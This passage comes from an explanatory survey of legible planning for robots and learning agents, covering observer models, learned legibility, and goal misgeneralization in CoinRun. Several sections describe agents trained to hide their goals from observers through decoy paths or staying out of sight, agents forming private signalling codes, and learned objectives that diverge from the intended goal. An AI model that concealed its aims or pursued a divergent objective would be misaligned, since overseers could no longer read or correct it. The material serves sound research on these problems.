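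An agent with an unlisted goal could use M0 to warn the observer. A first step down is equally wasteful for A and B, and it raises her belief in random behaviour from 0.33 to 0.68. But it also adds two steps to the route to (5,0), and a broken robot might make the same move. The agent could instead move as if heading for B, which is explicable because it fits one of the observer's explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this reinforces a false belief, and they compare it to a white lie.

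To identify a goal that is not on her list, the observer has to think of new possibilities while she watches, as the people in the word game of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did. Suppose she starts by considering every cell in the grid equally likely. After the agent takes five steps right, she thinks each cell straight ahead is about 11 times as likely as a cell such as (8,4), which is also ahead but in another row. But she cannot tell whether the goal is (5,0) or (6,0) until the agent stops.

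### Expecting a more careful or more careless agent

Even if the true goal is on the observer's list, the planner may model the observer wrongly in other ways. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the usual setting for legible planning, in which the observer's expectations match the robot's real model in everything except the goal. *Explicability?* (2018) lists other things that can differ in practice: the agent's beliefs, capabilities and reward function, what the observer can see, and how much she can compute.

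The rationality parameter β covers two of these differences. Sreedharan and colleagues explain that it reflects both how capable the observer thinks the agent is and how well she can tell apart plans of similar cost. A designer therefore can't set it by studying the agent alone.

The user studies described earlier tested whole planners, so they don't isolate the effect of a wrong β, but the grid gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose a planner assumes β = 2 when the observer's β is really 0.5. After one step right towards B, the planner calculates that the observer's belief in B is 0.98 and may stop signalling. The observer's belief is actually only 0.73, and it would take three steps right in total to pass 0.95.

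The same parameter affects how soon she notices that her list is wrong. The next table shows this for the earlier agent that walks to the unlisted cell at (5,0), when she starts with equal belief in A, B and random behaviour.

| Observer's β | Belief in B on arrival | Belief in random behaviour on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An observer who expects many mistakes treats walking past B as one more mistake. An observer who expects few quickly gives up on B.

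### Getting the observer's idea of efficiency wrong

The observer judges a movement by what she thinks an efficient one looks like, and the planner represents that judgement with a cost function. Researchers usually write this function by hand. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared people's guesses with ten such scoring formulas from six papers.

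They first filmed a robot arm as it reached for one of three coloured objects along eight hand-designed paths. From each film they made four clips, which ended a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way along the path. Each of 640 online participants watched the four clips of one path, shortest first, and guessed the object after each clip. The share of correct guesses for each clip was the human measure of its legibility.

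Wallkotter and colleagues then scored the same clips with each formula. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a formula ranks the clips in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Most correlations were around 0.5 in absolute value, with the clear exception of a formula that uses people's guesses in its calculation.

Several formulas had negative correlations, so they tended to give higher scores to clips that people found harder to read. Wallkotter and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for path length. Longer clips show more of the path, which helps people guess but also increases the penalty and lowers the score. By the same reasoning, a formula whose score rises as the path unfolds could correlate with people's guesses without distinguishing good paths from bad ones. A correlation of 0.5 may therefore overstate how well some of these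 formulas evaluate the shape of a movement.

The study is a limited test of cost functions because the ten formulas differ in several ways, and Wallkotter and colleagues used the settings from the original papers without tuning them. But the paths they designed themselves show how hard it is to predict what people will infer. They designed two of these paths after discussions with colleagues. People read one particularly well but misread the start of the other, much as they misread the path designed to be confusing.

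### Obstacles the observer does not know about

Persiani and Hellström give an example in which the observer and the robot have different maps. A scout robot searches a building filled with toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a screen. The robot can detect obstacles, but the commander's map shows none. The planner measures the cost of each route on the robot's map and its legibility on the commander's. The legible route crosses some obstacles and has a higher cost than the optimal route, but it stays away from rooms that the commander might mistake for the goal.

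Persiani and Hellström illustrate this case with a drawing but do not measure what happens if the planner uses the wrong map. Their experiments simulate a different gap in the observer's knowledge by deleting some of the robot's actions from her view.

The two-goal grid shows what can happen when a planner is wrong about the observer's map. Suppose the true goal is B and obstacles block every first move except left. An observer who knows about the obstacles learns nothing from a step left, because any agent would have to take it, and her belief in B stays at 0.50. An observer who thinks the grid is open lowers her belief in B to 0.12. A planner that assumes she shares the robot's map would predict no change in her belief, so it would not choose later moves to correct it.

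To plan around this error, the robot needs a good estimate of the observer's map. Persiani and Hellström also assume that every plan on the robot's map has exactly one valid description in the observer's model. They suggest that the robot may have to explain itself if the two models differ too much.

### Watching from the wrong place

Wallkotter and colleagues also tested whether the viewing angle matters. They simulated a robot arm moving halfway along two paths towards one of four cubes and recorded each movement from three angles. Each of 102 participants saw both movements from one angle. The share of correct guesses changed with the angle, although all participants saw the same two movements.

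Eight of the ten formulas ignore the viewing angle, so they gave each movement the same score from all three angles. A 2016 formula by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa accounts for the angle by projecting the path onto the observer's view before scoring it, but it was still not the best formula. It builds on the earlier legibility score of Dragan and colleagues, which correlated negatively with people's guesses here because it wrongly rated the straighter path as more legible. But there were only two paths, so a formula that ranked them at random would be wrong half the time.

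An observer may also see only one region of the space. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this case for an agent moving towards one of several goals, and calculates the legibility score of Dragan and colleagues from only the visible part of each path.

| Path | Legibility score for the observer |
|---|---|
| Planned for an observer who sees everything | 0.333 |
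| Straight line to the goal | 0.440 |
| Planned for what the observer can see | 0.452 |

When the planner assumes the observer has a full view, its path curves away from the other goals and also away from the region she can see. That makes it less legible to her than a straight line, which involves no legible planning. Planning for her actual view raises legibility by only 0.012 over the straight line, so in this case the wrong assumption lowers legibility far more than the right one raises it. The observer in this test is the same formula that the planner uses, so the figures don't measure what a person would infer.

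### What people infer when they watch a robot learn

The observer models above cover only inferences about which goal the agent has, but people try to work out more than that. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies what people infer from the behaviour of agents that are still learning.

In the first experiment, nine people watched videos of an agent learning by trial and error to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and described what they thought was happening. Hilpert and colleagues sorted their 264 statements into themes. Fifty were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. Many of the others were about subjects that came up too rarely to form a theme, such as the agent's feelings.

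Some participants also thought the agent had goals that its training did not include. For example, one inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward contained nothing about safety.

In the second experiment, 34 people gave 816 responses to a questionnaire. One simulated robot learned to clean a room without breaking furniture, and another learned to push a box of medicine across a table. Hilpert and colleagues told participants each robot's objectives and how its rewards worked. Participants still described other goals, such as saving time, pushing more accurately, or finding out how far the robot's arm could reach. Some said that the robot had no goal.

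Participants' inferences changed as the robots improved. Early on, they often said that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but by the last videos they almost never said this.

Hilpert and colleagues asked people directly about goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, so the questionnaire can't show how often people think about each one unprompted. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe the agent in human terms.

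The results still matter for legible planning because they show another way an observer can explain wasteful behaviour. A softmax observer counts a step away from the goal as a mistake, and an observer with an M0 hypothesis may count it as a sign of an unknown goal. A person may instead think the robot is exploring, in which case they learn little from the step about where the robot will eventually go.

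### Learning the observer model from data

Since hand-written observer models match people only roughly, a designer could instead train one on people's guesses. SLOT-V, a method that Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, introduced in the same year as their comparison of formulas, works in four steps:

1. A neural network takes the robot's position relative to one goal and outputs a number for how strongly that position suggests the goal.
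2. The program adds up these numbers along the path to get a score for the goal.
3. It repeats this for every goal and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the shares of people who would guess each goal.

The network processes one goal at a time, so it can handle any number of goals. In the tests, the robot reached for cubes on a table. After training on scenes with two, three, five or six cubes, SLOT-V reproduced the judgements of four hand-written observer models with 89% to nearly 100% accuracy in scenes with four or eight cubes. An adapted version of T-REX, an existing method that learns rewards from ranked examples, reached 75% to 86%.

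SLOT-V needed about 10,000 different labelled paths to reach 80% accuracy, and T-REX needed about ten times as many. Wallkötter and colleagues used labels from the hand-written models to show that the method could learn and to find out how much human data it would need. They conclude that 10,000 paths are still too many for people to label.

The cost of human labels depends on how many guesses each path needs. In the comparison of ten formulas, about 80 people guessed the goal of each clip, each earning $0.60 for four clips. At that rate, 10,000 paths would need 800,000 guesses and cost about $120,000. One guess per path would cost about $1,500, but a single guess is a much noisier label than those in the tests, so the network would probably need more paths.

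Wallkötter and colleagues also suggest making learning easier by replacing the network with an explicit formula and training only a few of its values. A designer could estimate β this way, which should take far fewer guesses than training a network. However, any other errors in the formula's assumptions would remain.

Learning from people leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. SLOT-V divides all its probability among the listed goals, so if the true goal were unlisted, it would be as confident in a listed one as the softmax observer in the grid. The network's only input is the robot's position relative to a goal, so it can't represent a fixed obstacle or whether the observer knows about it.

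### Several observers at once

A robot in a shared space may have several observers with different beliefs. Suppose that in the three-goal grid used earlier, one observer has nearly ruled out C and another has nearly ruled out A. A step right gives the first observer more information and a step up gives the second more, so no first step is best for both. After the robot has taken one step in each direction, both observers give B a probability of 0.86.

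The planner has to track a separate belief for each observer who starts with different expectations or sees different things. In a 625-cell maze with three goals and beliefs rounded to multiples of 0.1, adding a second such observer raises the number of planning states from 41,250 to about 2.7 million.

Robot motion planners avoid tracking beliefs by scoring whole paths. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes an earlier method by Faria and colleagues that chooses the best motion for the observers as a group. *Legibot* (2024) generates motion for service robots and tests it from the viewpoints of two observers, one of whom is the person the robot is approaching.

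Yammanuru and colleagues also allow for observers whom the agent doesn't want to inform. Each observer has a region they can see and a weight between −1 and 1. The planner aims to be legible to observers with positive weights and to hide the goal from those with negative weights. Their program, DUBIOUS, starts with a straight path and repeatedly tries random changes to improve the path's score.

DUBIOUS can hide the goal by moving towards a decoy or by staying out of the hostile observer's sight. The table gives legibility scores for each observer. A lower score for the hostile observer is better for the agent.

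| What the observers can see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that partly overlap, weights 1 and −1 | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of sight | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly region inside the hostile one, weights 1 and −0.25 | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile region inside the friendly one, weights 0.25 and −1 | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
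| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

If the regions overlap only partly, the agent can inform the friendly observer first and then avoid the hostile one. If one region lies inside the other, each observer's score falls by a similar amount, because the agent can't mislead one without misleading the other.

In the second case, the friendly observer has four times the hostile one's weight, but the decoy path still leaves her worse informed than a straight line would. Yammanuru and colleagues' objective counts each observer's result in proportion to their weight. Under it, the straight line would score about 0.57 and the decoy path about 0.54. DUBIOUS can pick the worse path because it minimises a cost function that rewards movement towards the decoy, instead of using that objective directly.

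Also, the longer the program ran, the more extreme its paths became, as with the optimisers that Dragan and Srinivasa had to constrain. Yammanuru and colleagues assume that the observers stand still and that the agent knows what each of them can see. They did not run tests with human observers.

### Is a rough observer model good enough?

A designer could reply that a planner doesn't need an accurate observer model, because it only has to rank the available moves. The grid examples support this when β is the only error, since a wrong β changes how strongly a move counts as evidence but not which move is best. In the two-goal grid, a first step right is the most informative move towards B for every β above zero. In the three-goal grid, each observer's better first step is also the same for every β above zero.

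User studies by Faria and colleagues and by Dragan and Srinivasa also support the reply, because people inferred goals better from legible behaviour even though both planners assumed a simple observer.

But the conditions in these experiments were favourable. Participants knew which objects or areas the robot might be heading for, so an unlisted goal could not mislead them. The baseline was also a movement planned without considering the observer, so even a rough model of the observer had room to improve on it.

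Other errors do change which move is best. In the simulation with a partial view, the wrong model made the agent's path less legible than a straight line. In the example with hidden obstacles, a move that should have given the observer no information led her to believe that the agent was going to the wrong goal. A designer with little information about the observer should therefore use it first to get the list of goals, the observer's view and her map right. An error in β mainly affects when the agent stops signalling and how large a detour it takes.

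Wallkotter and colleagues offer a practical way to check a rough model. A designer collects people's guesses once, for a fixed set of paths seen from the relevant viewpoints, and can then compare any number of formulas with those guesses. The paths have to cover the situations the robot will face, and Wallkotter and colleagues say nobody yet knows how many paths are enough.

Such a check also records people's guesses at only one time. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people who know a robot is trying to be legible to be more tolerant of detours, because they may take the detours as signals. They also cite a hypothesis that strange behaviour surprises people less the second time. An observer model that fits people on their first day with a robot may therefore fit them less well after a month.

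## Can legible behaviour be trained into a neural network policy?

Legible planners compute a value for each state or search from one state to the next. Neither method works well if the agent acts on images or continuous positions. Neural networks can handle these inputs, so researchers have tried to make learned policies legible. Some adjust a network's choices after training, some reward an agent during training for revealing its goal, and others train a robot on movements that are already expressive.

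### Adjusting a policy after training

Persiani and Hellström leave the training itself alone. Their agent has one policy for each candidate goal, and the observer asks which of these policies an action came from. If she starts each step with equal belief in all of them, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | s, a) = π(a | s, g) / Σ_h π(a | s, h)

The agent then takes the action with the highest adjusted value:

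Q_leg(s, a) = Q_g(s, a) + λ log P(g | s, a)

The weight λ sets how much legibility counts relative to the task. The logarithm is 0 if only the agent's own policy would take the action, and becomes more negative as the action better fits the other policies.

In the two-goal grid, with A at (−3,4) and B at (3,4), a first step right or up has a Q-value of −7 for B. With λ = 1 and β = 1, the adjusted values are −7.13 for right and −7.69 for up, so the agent goes right.

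The agent will take a longer route only if the weight is larger. An efficient move towards B has a probability of at least 0.25 if the goal is B, since there are only four moves, and at most 1 if the goal is A. The observer's belief in B after such a move is therefore at least 0.2, and its logarithm is at least −1.61. A wasted step loses 2, so with two goals, λ must exceed 1.24 for any detour to be worthwhile.

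Persiani and Hellström first tested the method on a 7 by 7 grid with goals in three corners, using tables of Q-values and λ = 1. The ordinary policies went to a wall next to the goal and followed it. The legible policies chose the wall that did not also suggest another goal.

Their second test used a deep Q-network that steers through tunnels. The agent earns 1 for each cell of its own colour and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the run. There were four colours, so there were four candidate policies.

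| Weight λ | Share of own colour's reward collected | Share of other colours' reward collected | Tunnels completed | Observer's average belief in the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

A random guess would give 0.25, so the ordinary policy was barely legible by this measure. The agent became more legible mainly by avoiding cells of other colours. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the losses are noticeable only at high weights, which is true of the reward for colours but not of crashes. The share of tunnels in which the agent crashed rose from 1% to 5% even at the lowest weight. Raising λ from 1 to 5 added only 0.03 to the observer's belief, while crashes rose to 13% of tunnels.

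The observer in this test judges each step without remembering earlier ones, so someone who remembered the whole run could be more confident than these figures suggest. The adjustment also looks only one step ahead, so it can make the present action more informative but doesn't steer the agent towards places where later actions would reveal more.

### Rewarding information about the goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, build legibility into the training objective, which lets the agent plan ahead for it:

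J = E[total reward] + λ I(A; G | S)

The second term is the mutual information between the action A and the goal G, given the state S. It measures how much an observer who knows the state can learn about the goal from the action. It is 0 if the agent acts the same way whatever its goal is. With two equally likely goals, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the agent's actions for the two goals never overlap. A negative λ rewards the agent for hiding its goal.

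To calculate this term, the program averages the policies for all the goals into a base policy π₀, which describes how the agent acts when nobody knows its goal. The information is then

I(A; G | S) = E[ Σ_a π(a | s, g) log( π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s) ) ]

Training repeats three steps:

1. The program draws a goal at random and runs the agent with it.
2. At each step, it adds λ times the sum inside the brackets to the reward.
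3. It changes the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and also to make the agent's choices in the current state differ more from the base policy.

The added reward teaches the agent to move to states where it can reveal its goal later, while the direct change makes its actions reveal more about the goal in its current state. Both work with neural networks, but Strouse and colleagues used a table for the agent's policy in their main grid test.

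That grid had 5 by 5 cells and two goals, in the top left and top right corners. Agents with λ = 0.025 mostly went left or right immediately, while agents with λ = −0.025 went up as far as they could before turning. Both kinds of route can be equally short, so agents revealed or hid their goals without losing reward.

Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first. It took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid the goal than when it shared it. When the first agent was trained without any information term, the second agent's results were closer to those with sharing than to those with hiding, so rewarding openness accounted for the smaller part of that difference.

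In another game, the agent had to pick up a key before opening one of two doors. An agent trained to share its goal took the shortest route, just like an agent trained without the information term. From about half of the starting positions, an agent trained to hide its goal took a longer route to fetch a master key. In these experiments, then, agents gave up reward to hide their goal but not to reveal it.

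The formula Strouse and colleagues use implies an observer who knows exactly how the agent would act for each goal, although they present their agent's not needing a model of the observer as an advantage. For such an observer, the average of log P(g | s, a) over the agent's actions equals the information term plus a constant. So the two methods reward the same quantity, but Persiani and Hellström calculate it from fixed policies, while Strouse and colleagues use policies that change during training.

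### Rewarding a teammate's understanding

In some multi-agent tasks, one agent's success depends on another agent inferring its goal. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent a bonus whenever its last action improved its teammate's belief:

r̃_t = r_t + λ ( D(b_t, g) − D(b_{t+1}, g) )

D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the teammate's belief b is from certainty about the true goal g. As the paper writes it, D is infinite if the teammate gives any probability to another goal, so a program would have to replace the zeros with small numbers or swap the two distributions. With the distributions swapped, D is −log b(g), and the bonus is the increase in log b(g).

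Because each bonus is a difference, the bonuses over a run largely cancel. Their total cannot exceed λ log N for N equally likely goals, however long the run lasts. The information reward has no such limit, since the agent collects it at every step. At λ = 0.025, an agent that does not discount future rewards could match the reward of 1 for finishing by taking 58 fully revealing steps. Runs in that grid could last up to 100 steps, so the discount must be strong enough to discourage lingering.

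The main test was the paper's leader-and-follower task, in a maze of 10 by 16 cells with four exits. Each agent loses 0.1 per move and earns 1 when both arrive. Without the bonus, the follower identified the correct exit in under 70% of runs and needed nearly half the journey to do so. As λ rose, its accuracy approached 100%, and the time it needed fell to about a quarter of the journey.

The team's task reward was highest at λ = 0.01 and fell considerably at 0.1. If D is −log b(g), the bonuses at 0.01 add up to at most 0.014, a seventh of the penalty for one move, so they could only decide between nearly equal routes. Even at 0.1, they could offset the penalty for only one extra move. The drop suggests either that D in the program was much larger than −log b(g) or that the bonus interfered with learning.

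| Task | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with four exits | Table of Q-values, with legibility bonus | 0.89 |
| | Table of Q-values, each agent learning alone | 0.54 |
| | Deep Q-network, with legibility bonus | −0.11 |
| Navigation with six landmarks | DDPG (a network method for continuous actions), with legibility bonus | −1.39 |
| | Deep Q-network, with legibility bonus | −1.88 |
| | Value decomposition (a standard team method), no bonus | −1.88 |

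In the maze, the bonus raised the deep Q-network's success rate by 10%, but the network still scored far below a tabular method without the bonus. In the second task, three agents in a continuous space each watch the one ahead, and the best network method clearly beat the standard team methods. But those methods also lacked a component for recognising goals, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the bonus.

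*Teammates, Am I Clear?* trains networks in two stages. First, all the agents learn a policy that is good for the team's task. The second stage keeps the followers fixed and trains the leader on the PoLMDP score, calculated from the first stage's Q-values. The follower uses Bayesian inference to work out the leader's next target.

In a foraging game, two agents had to collect six food items together on grids of 5 by 5 to 20 by 20 cells. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes, and there was almost no difference on the other two. On the three largest grids, the follower identified each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner.

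In a pursuit game tested by Faria, Melo and Paiva, two hunters chased seven fleeing prey. On the smallest grid, the legible team needed about 90 steps and the ordinary team 113, but neither was faster on the two larger grids. The researchers suggest that a leader who signals instead of chasing directly gives the prey time to gather. In both games, teams with a legible leader were on average at least as fast as teams with an ordinary one, so a leader that ignores the task reward in its second stage of training does not necessarily slow its team.

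### Learning from expressive demonstrations

Robot arms often learn by imitation instead of from rewards. A diffusion policy is a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by removing a little noise at a time. During training, the program adds noise ε to a demonstrated movement, and the network ε_θ learns to estimate that noise from the noisy movement x_k, the noise level k and the robot's observations o, which include its goal:

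minimise E ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_k, k, o) ‖²

This objective has no term for legibility. A designer can add legibility by steering the noise removal or by choosing the demonstrations.

Legibility Diffuser (2024) steers the noise removal so that it pulls the movement away from the wrong goal while the robot heads for the right one. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) point out that a designer has to set the strength of this pull by hand, and that the method exaggerates movements even when the goal is already obvious.

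Their own method chooses the demonstrations:

1. A base network of about 70 million parameters learns from 200 simulated demonstrations, which range from nearly straight lines to strongly curved paths.
2. The program freezes this network and trains a much smaller one on the most legible 20% of the demonstrations, using the same kind of error. The small network outputs two vectors, u and v, that change a middle layer h of the base network to u ⊙ h + v, where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.
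3. A second small network learns in the same way from the most efficient 20%.
4. When the robot moves, a geometric test checks whether the other goal lies inside an ellipse between the robot and its target. If it does, the robot uses the legible network, and otherwise it uses the efficient one.

Jacquet Crétides and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm and a simulated wheeled robot, each with two goals. They report that it improved legibility in ambiguous scenes and kept movements efficient in the others.

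Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, let the designer set the level of legibility. They label each demonstration with a number from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. One network learns to produce a path for a requested legibility level, and a second turns the path into robot movements. In simulation, a robot had to reach one of two blocks, in two or three dimensions. The table shows how far its path stayed from the wrong block, with the early part of the path weighted more heavily.

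| Method | Plane, first block | Plane, second block | 3D, first block | 3D, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 1.54 | 1.23 | 3.05 | 3.24 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 1.97 | 1.67 | 3.85 | 3.95 |
| Method of Shi and colleagues at its most legible setting | 1.96 | 1.65 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Most legible demonstrations | 2.02 | 1.69 | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Both legible methods nearly matched the best demonstrations in three columns and exceeded them in the fourth. All the policies reached the right block every time. Shi and colleagues do not report path lengths, so it is unknown whether the extra legibility made the paths longer.

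Distance from the wrong goal is a poor substitute for an observer's belief. In the two-goal grid, a first step down leaves the agent 5.83 cells from A in a straight line, while a step right leaves it 5.66 cells away. The step down therefore scores higher, although a softmax observer learns nothing from it and it also takes the agent away from B.

Shi and colleagues also use a second score, which calculates the observer's belief from the robot's position alone and favours the nearest goal. If A is at (−1,4) instead, the observer expects the robot to go to A even before the robot moves. The PoLMDP score also favours the nearest goal.

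### What the networks still need

A network removes the need for a table over states. In the tunnel task, the agent sees 240 cells ahead. Even if each cell could only be empty or blocked, there would be about 10^72 possible views, too many to store in a table.

The legible planner's other requirements still apply. Each method gives the agent a goal label during training, but this does not guarantee that the agent pursues the goal the label describes. Each method also needs other goals or policies to contrast with the true one. The tunnel agent runs its network once for every candidate policy at each step, and the information term averages over all goals. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' encoder takes five numbers for each goal, so a scene with more goals needs a larger encoder.

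The methods also still depend on an observer, even where nobody specifies one.

| Method | Candidate goals | Observer during training | What measured the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy regularisation (Persiani and Hellström) | 3 and 4 | Copy of the agent's Q-values | The same copy |
| Information regularisation (Strouse and colleagues) | 2 | Implied: knows the agent's policy for every goal | A second agent trained by watching this one |
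| Active legibility | 4 and 6 | The teammate's goal recogniser | The same teammate |
| Legible teams | 6 and 7 | PoLMDP score from learned Q-values | A follower that infers goals by Bayes' rule |
| Style-conditioned diffusion (Jacquet Crétides and colleagues) | 2 | None, but a ranking of demonstrations by legibility | Distance from the wrong goal |
| Adjustable diffusion (Shi and colleagues) | 2 | Belief based on position | The same belief, and distance from the wrong goal |

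### Legible to a copy of itself

In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) model the observer as a copy of the agent because an agent generally can't know what model a person is using. Giving the two models the same structure also lets a designer compare them without translating between them. Their method allows the observer to have different Q-values from the agent, but they did not test that.

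If the agent has learned its task well, a copy of it is a sensible first guess at the observer model. Its Q-values then describe what is efficient for each goal, and the softmax observer assumes people judge by efficiency. In Faria's user study, people inferred the robot's goal better from PoLMDP behaviour, and PoLMDP also uses an optimal agent's Q-functions as its observer model.

A copy can go wrong in at least three ways. First, it can share the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent in the two-goal grid wrongly learned that a first step down is as good for B as a step right. With β = 1, its copy gives B a probability of 0.84 after either step, so the adjusted values of the two steps are equal and the agent may go down. A softmax observer with correct values would give B a probability of only 0.50 after a step down.

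An agent can also develop a private code during training. Suppose an agent in the same grid always steps up at the start if its goal is A, and right if its goal is B. Both steps are efficient, and together they carry 1 bit of information, the maximum. An observer who knows these habits is certain of the goal after one step, but an ordinary softmax observer still gives A a probability of 0.50 after a step up. Stepping left for A instead would raise that probability to 0.88, but the information term has the same value for both habits at that state.

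Strouse and colleagues note that, in their grid, an agent trained to share its goal can sometimes go up, as long as it does so for only one of the two goals. They also acknowledge that an observer with limited abilities might fail to decode the information, so the mutual information is only an upper limit on how much she can learn. Their second agent had 200,000 training steps to learn the first agent's habits, which a person meeting a robot for the first time would not have.

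The fixed policies that Persiani and Hellström use make such codes less likely, because the observer compares each action with policies that have not been altered to signal anything. But they do not prevent the third problem, that the agent may be better at the task than people are. Persiani and Hellström note that the behaviour of advanced agents, for example in competitive games, is often beyond human intuition. A copy of such an agent would recognise a clever move as evidence of the goal even when a person would see no reason for the move.

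Researchers could check for private codes without human participants by training several agents from different random starting points and letting each one's observer judge the others. Strouse and colleagues already trained five first agents of each kind, with ten second agents for each, but report results only for second agents paired with the first agent they learned from. If swapping the pairs removes the advantage of sharing, that advantage came from a private code. A swap would not reveal mistakes that all the agents share, so it can't replace a test with people.

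In such a test, people would watch short clips of the ordinary and the legible tunnel agent and guess which of the four colours it is seeking. The copy's belief in the right policy rose from 0.30 to 0.48 between λ = 0 and λ = 1. If people's accuracy did not also rise, the agent would have become legible only to its copy. A second group could first watch several runs with the answer revealed. If only that group improved, people could learn the agent's signals but would not understand them without training.

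In the user study in *The Mirror Agent Model*, a robot told people parts of its plan in words, and they guessed its goal sooner when it chose the most informative parts first. The study does not show whether legible behaviour can be trained into a neural network policy, because it tested which statements to make and not whether people can infer an agent's goal from its actions.

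## What is there to reveal when an agent's objective was learned and is written down nowhere?

Almost every legibility method described so far rewards an agent for making one known goal easier to infer. A planner knows that goal because it computes each action from the goal's reward function. In a trained network, three different things could take the goal's place:

- The given goal is what a designer or user tells the agent to achieve, for example through a goal label that the network takes as input.
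- The training reward is the number that the training program computes after each step and uses to adjust the network.
- The learned objective is whatever the trained agent in fact pursues.

A planner's given goal, reward and objective are the same. A trained agent's reward can differ from its given goal by design. In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the leader's goal is to reach an exit, but its reward also includes a bonus for changing a teammate's belief. The learned objective can differ from both the goal and the reward, because training only makes actions more likely if they earned reward in the training situations. The finished network contains no copy of the reward function.

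### An agent that walks past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels.

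The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

The number of coins an agent collects can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent with the same training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent that heads right often runs into the coin. The study suggests the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

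Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then went for the coin wherever it was.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- A mouse that always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
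- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, and it trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

Even after such a test, it can be unclear what the agent learned. The CoinRun agent might be moving right or heading for the end wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, so moving right fits its behaviour better.

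The network also has a critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

### Would legibility training expose the learned objective?

Suppose a designer trains agents in the two-goal grid, with a coin at (3,4) and a gem at (−3,4). The given goal is the coin, and the agents earn a bonus for raising an observer's belief that the coin is their goal. The observer considers only the coin and the gem as possible goals. One agent learns to go to the coin, and another learns to go to whichever object is on the right. Both take three steps right and then go up, so they convince the observer equally quickly and earn the same bonus.

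If the designer swaps the two objects, the second agent still goes right. After three steps, the observer is almost certain that the agent's goal is the gem, although it responds only to position.

The general argument has four steps:

1. An agent earns its legibility bonus by raising the observer's belief in the given goal.
2. In the training situations, the given goal and some other objective lead to the same actions.
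3. Agents with either objective therefore earn the same bonus, so the bonus does not favour the intended one.
4. In a new situation where the two objectives lead to different actions, the agent's signals do not tell the observer which objective it has.

The claim about the bonus fits most of the training methods described earlier. Strouse and colleagues' method is a partial exception because it rewards any information about the goal label, rather than belief in a particular goal. But that information is still about the label, not about what the agent learned to do in response to it.

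Making the two objectives lead to different actions is easier, because a designer can change the training situations. In CoinRun, a few levels with a moved coin were enough. In those levels, though, the ordinary reward already favours going to the coin, so the agent would improve without a legibility bonus.

The designer also needs to know which objectives to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to search for useful training situations automatically. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the agent gets. Training that concentrates on high-regret environments would select levels where the agent walks past the coin, as long as the program can generate them. In grid worlds, this kind of training resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on random environments, but it did not always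 find the policy it was meant to find.

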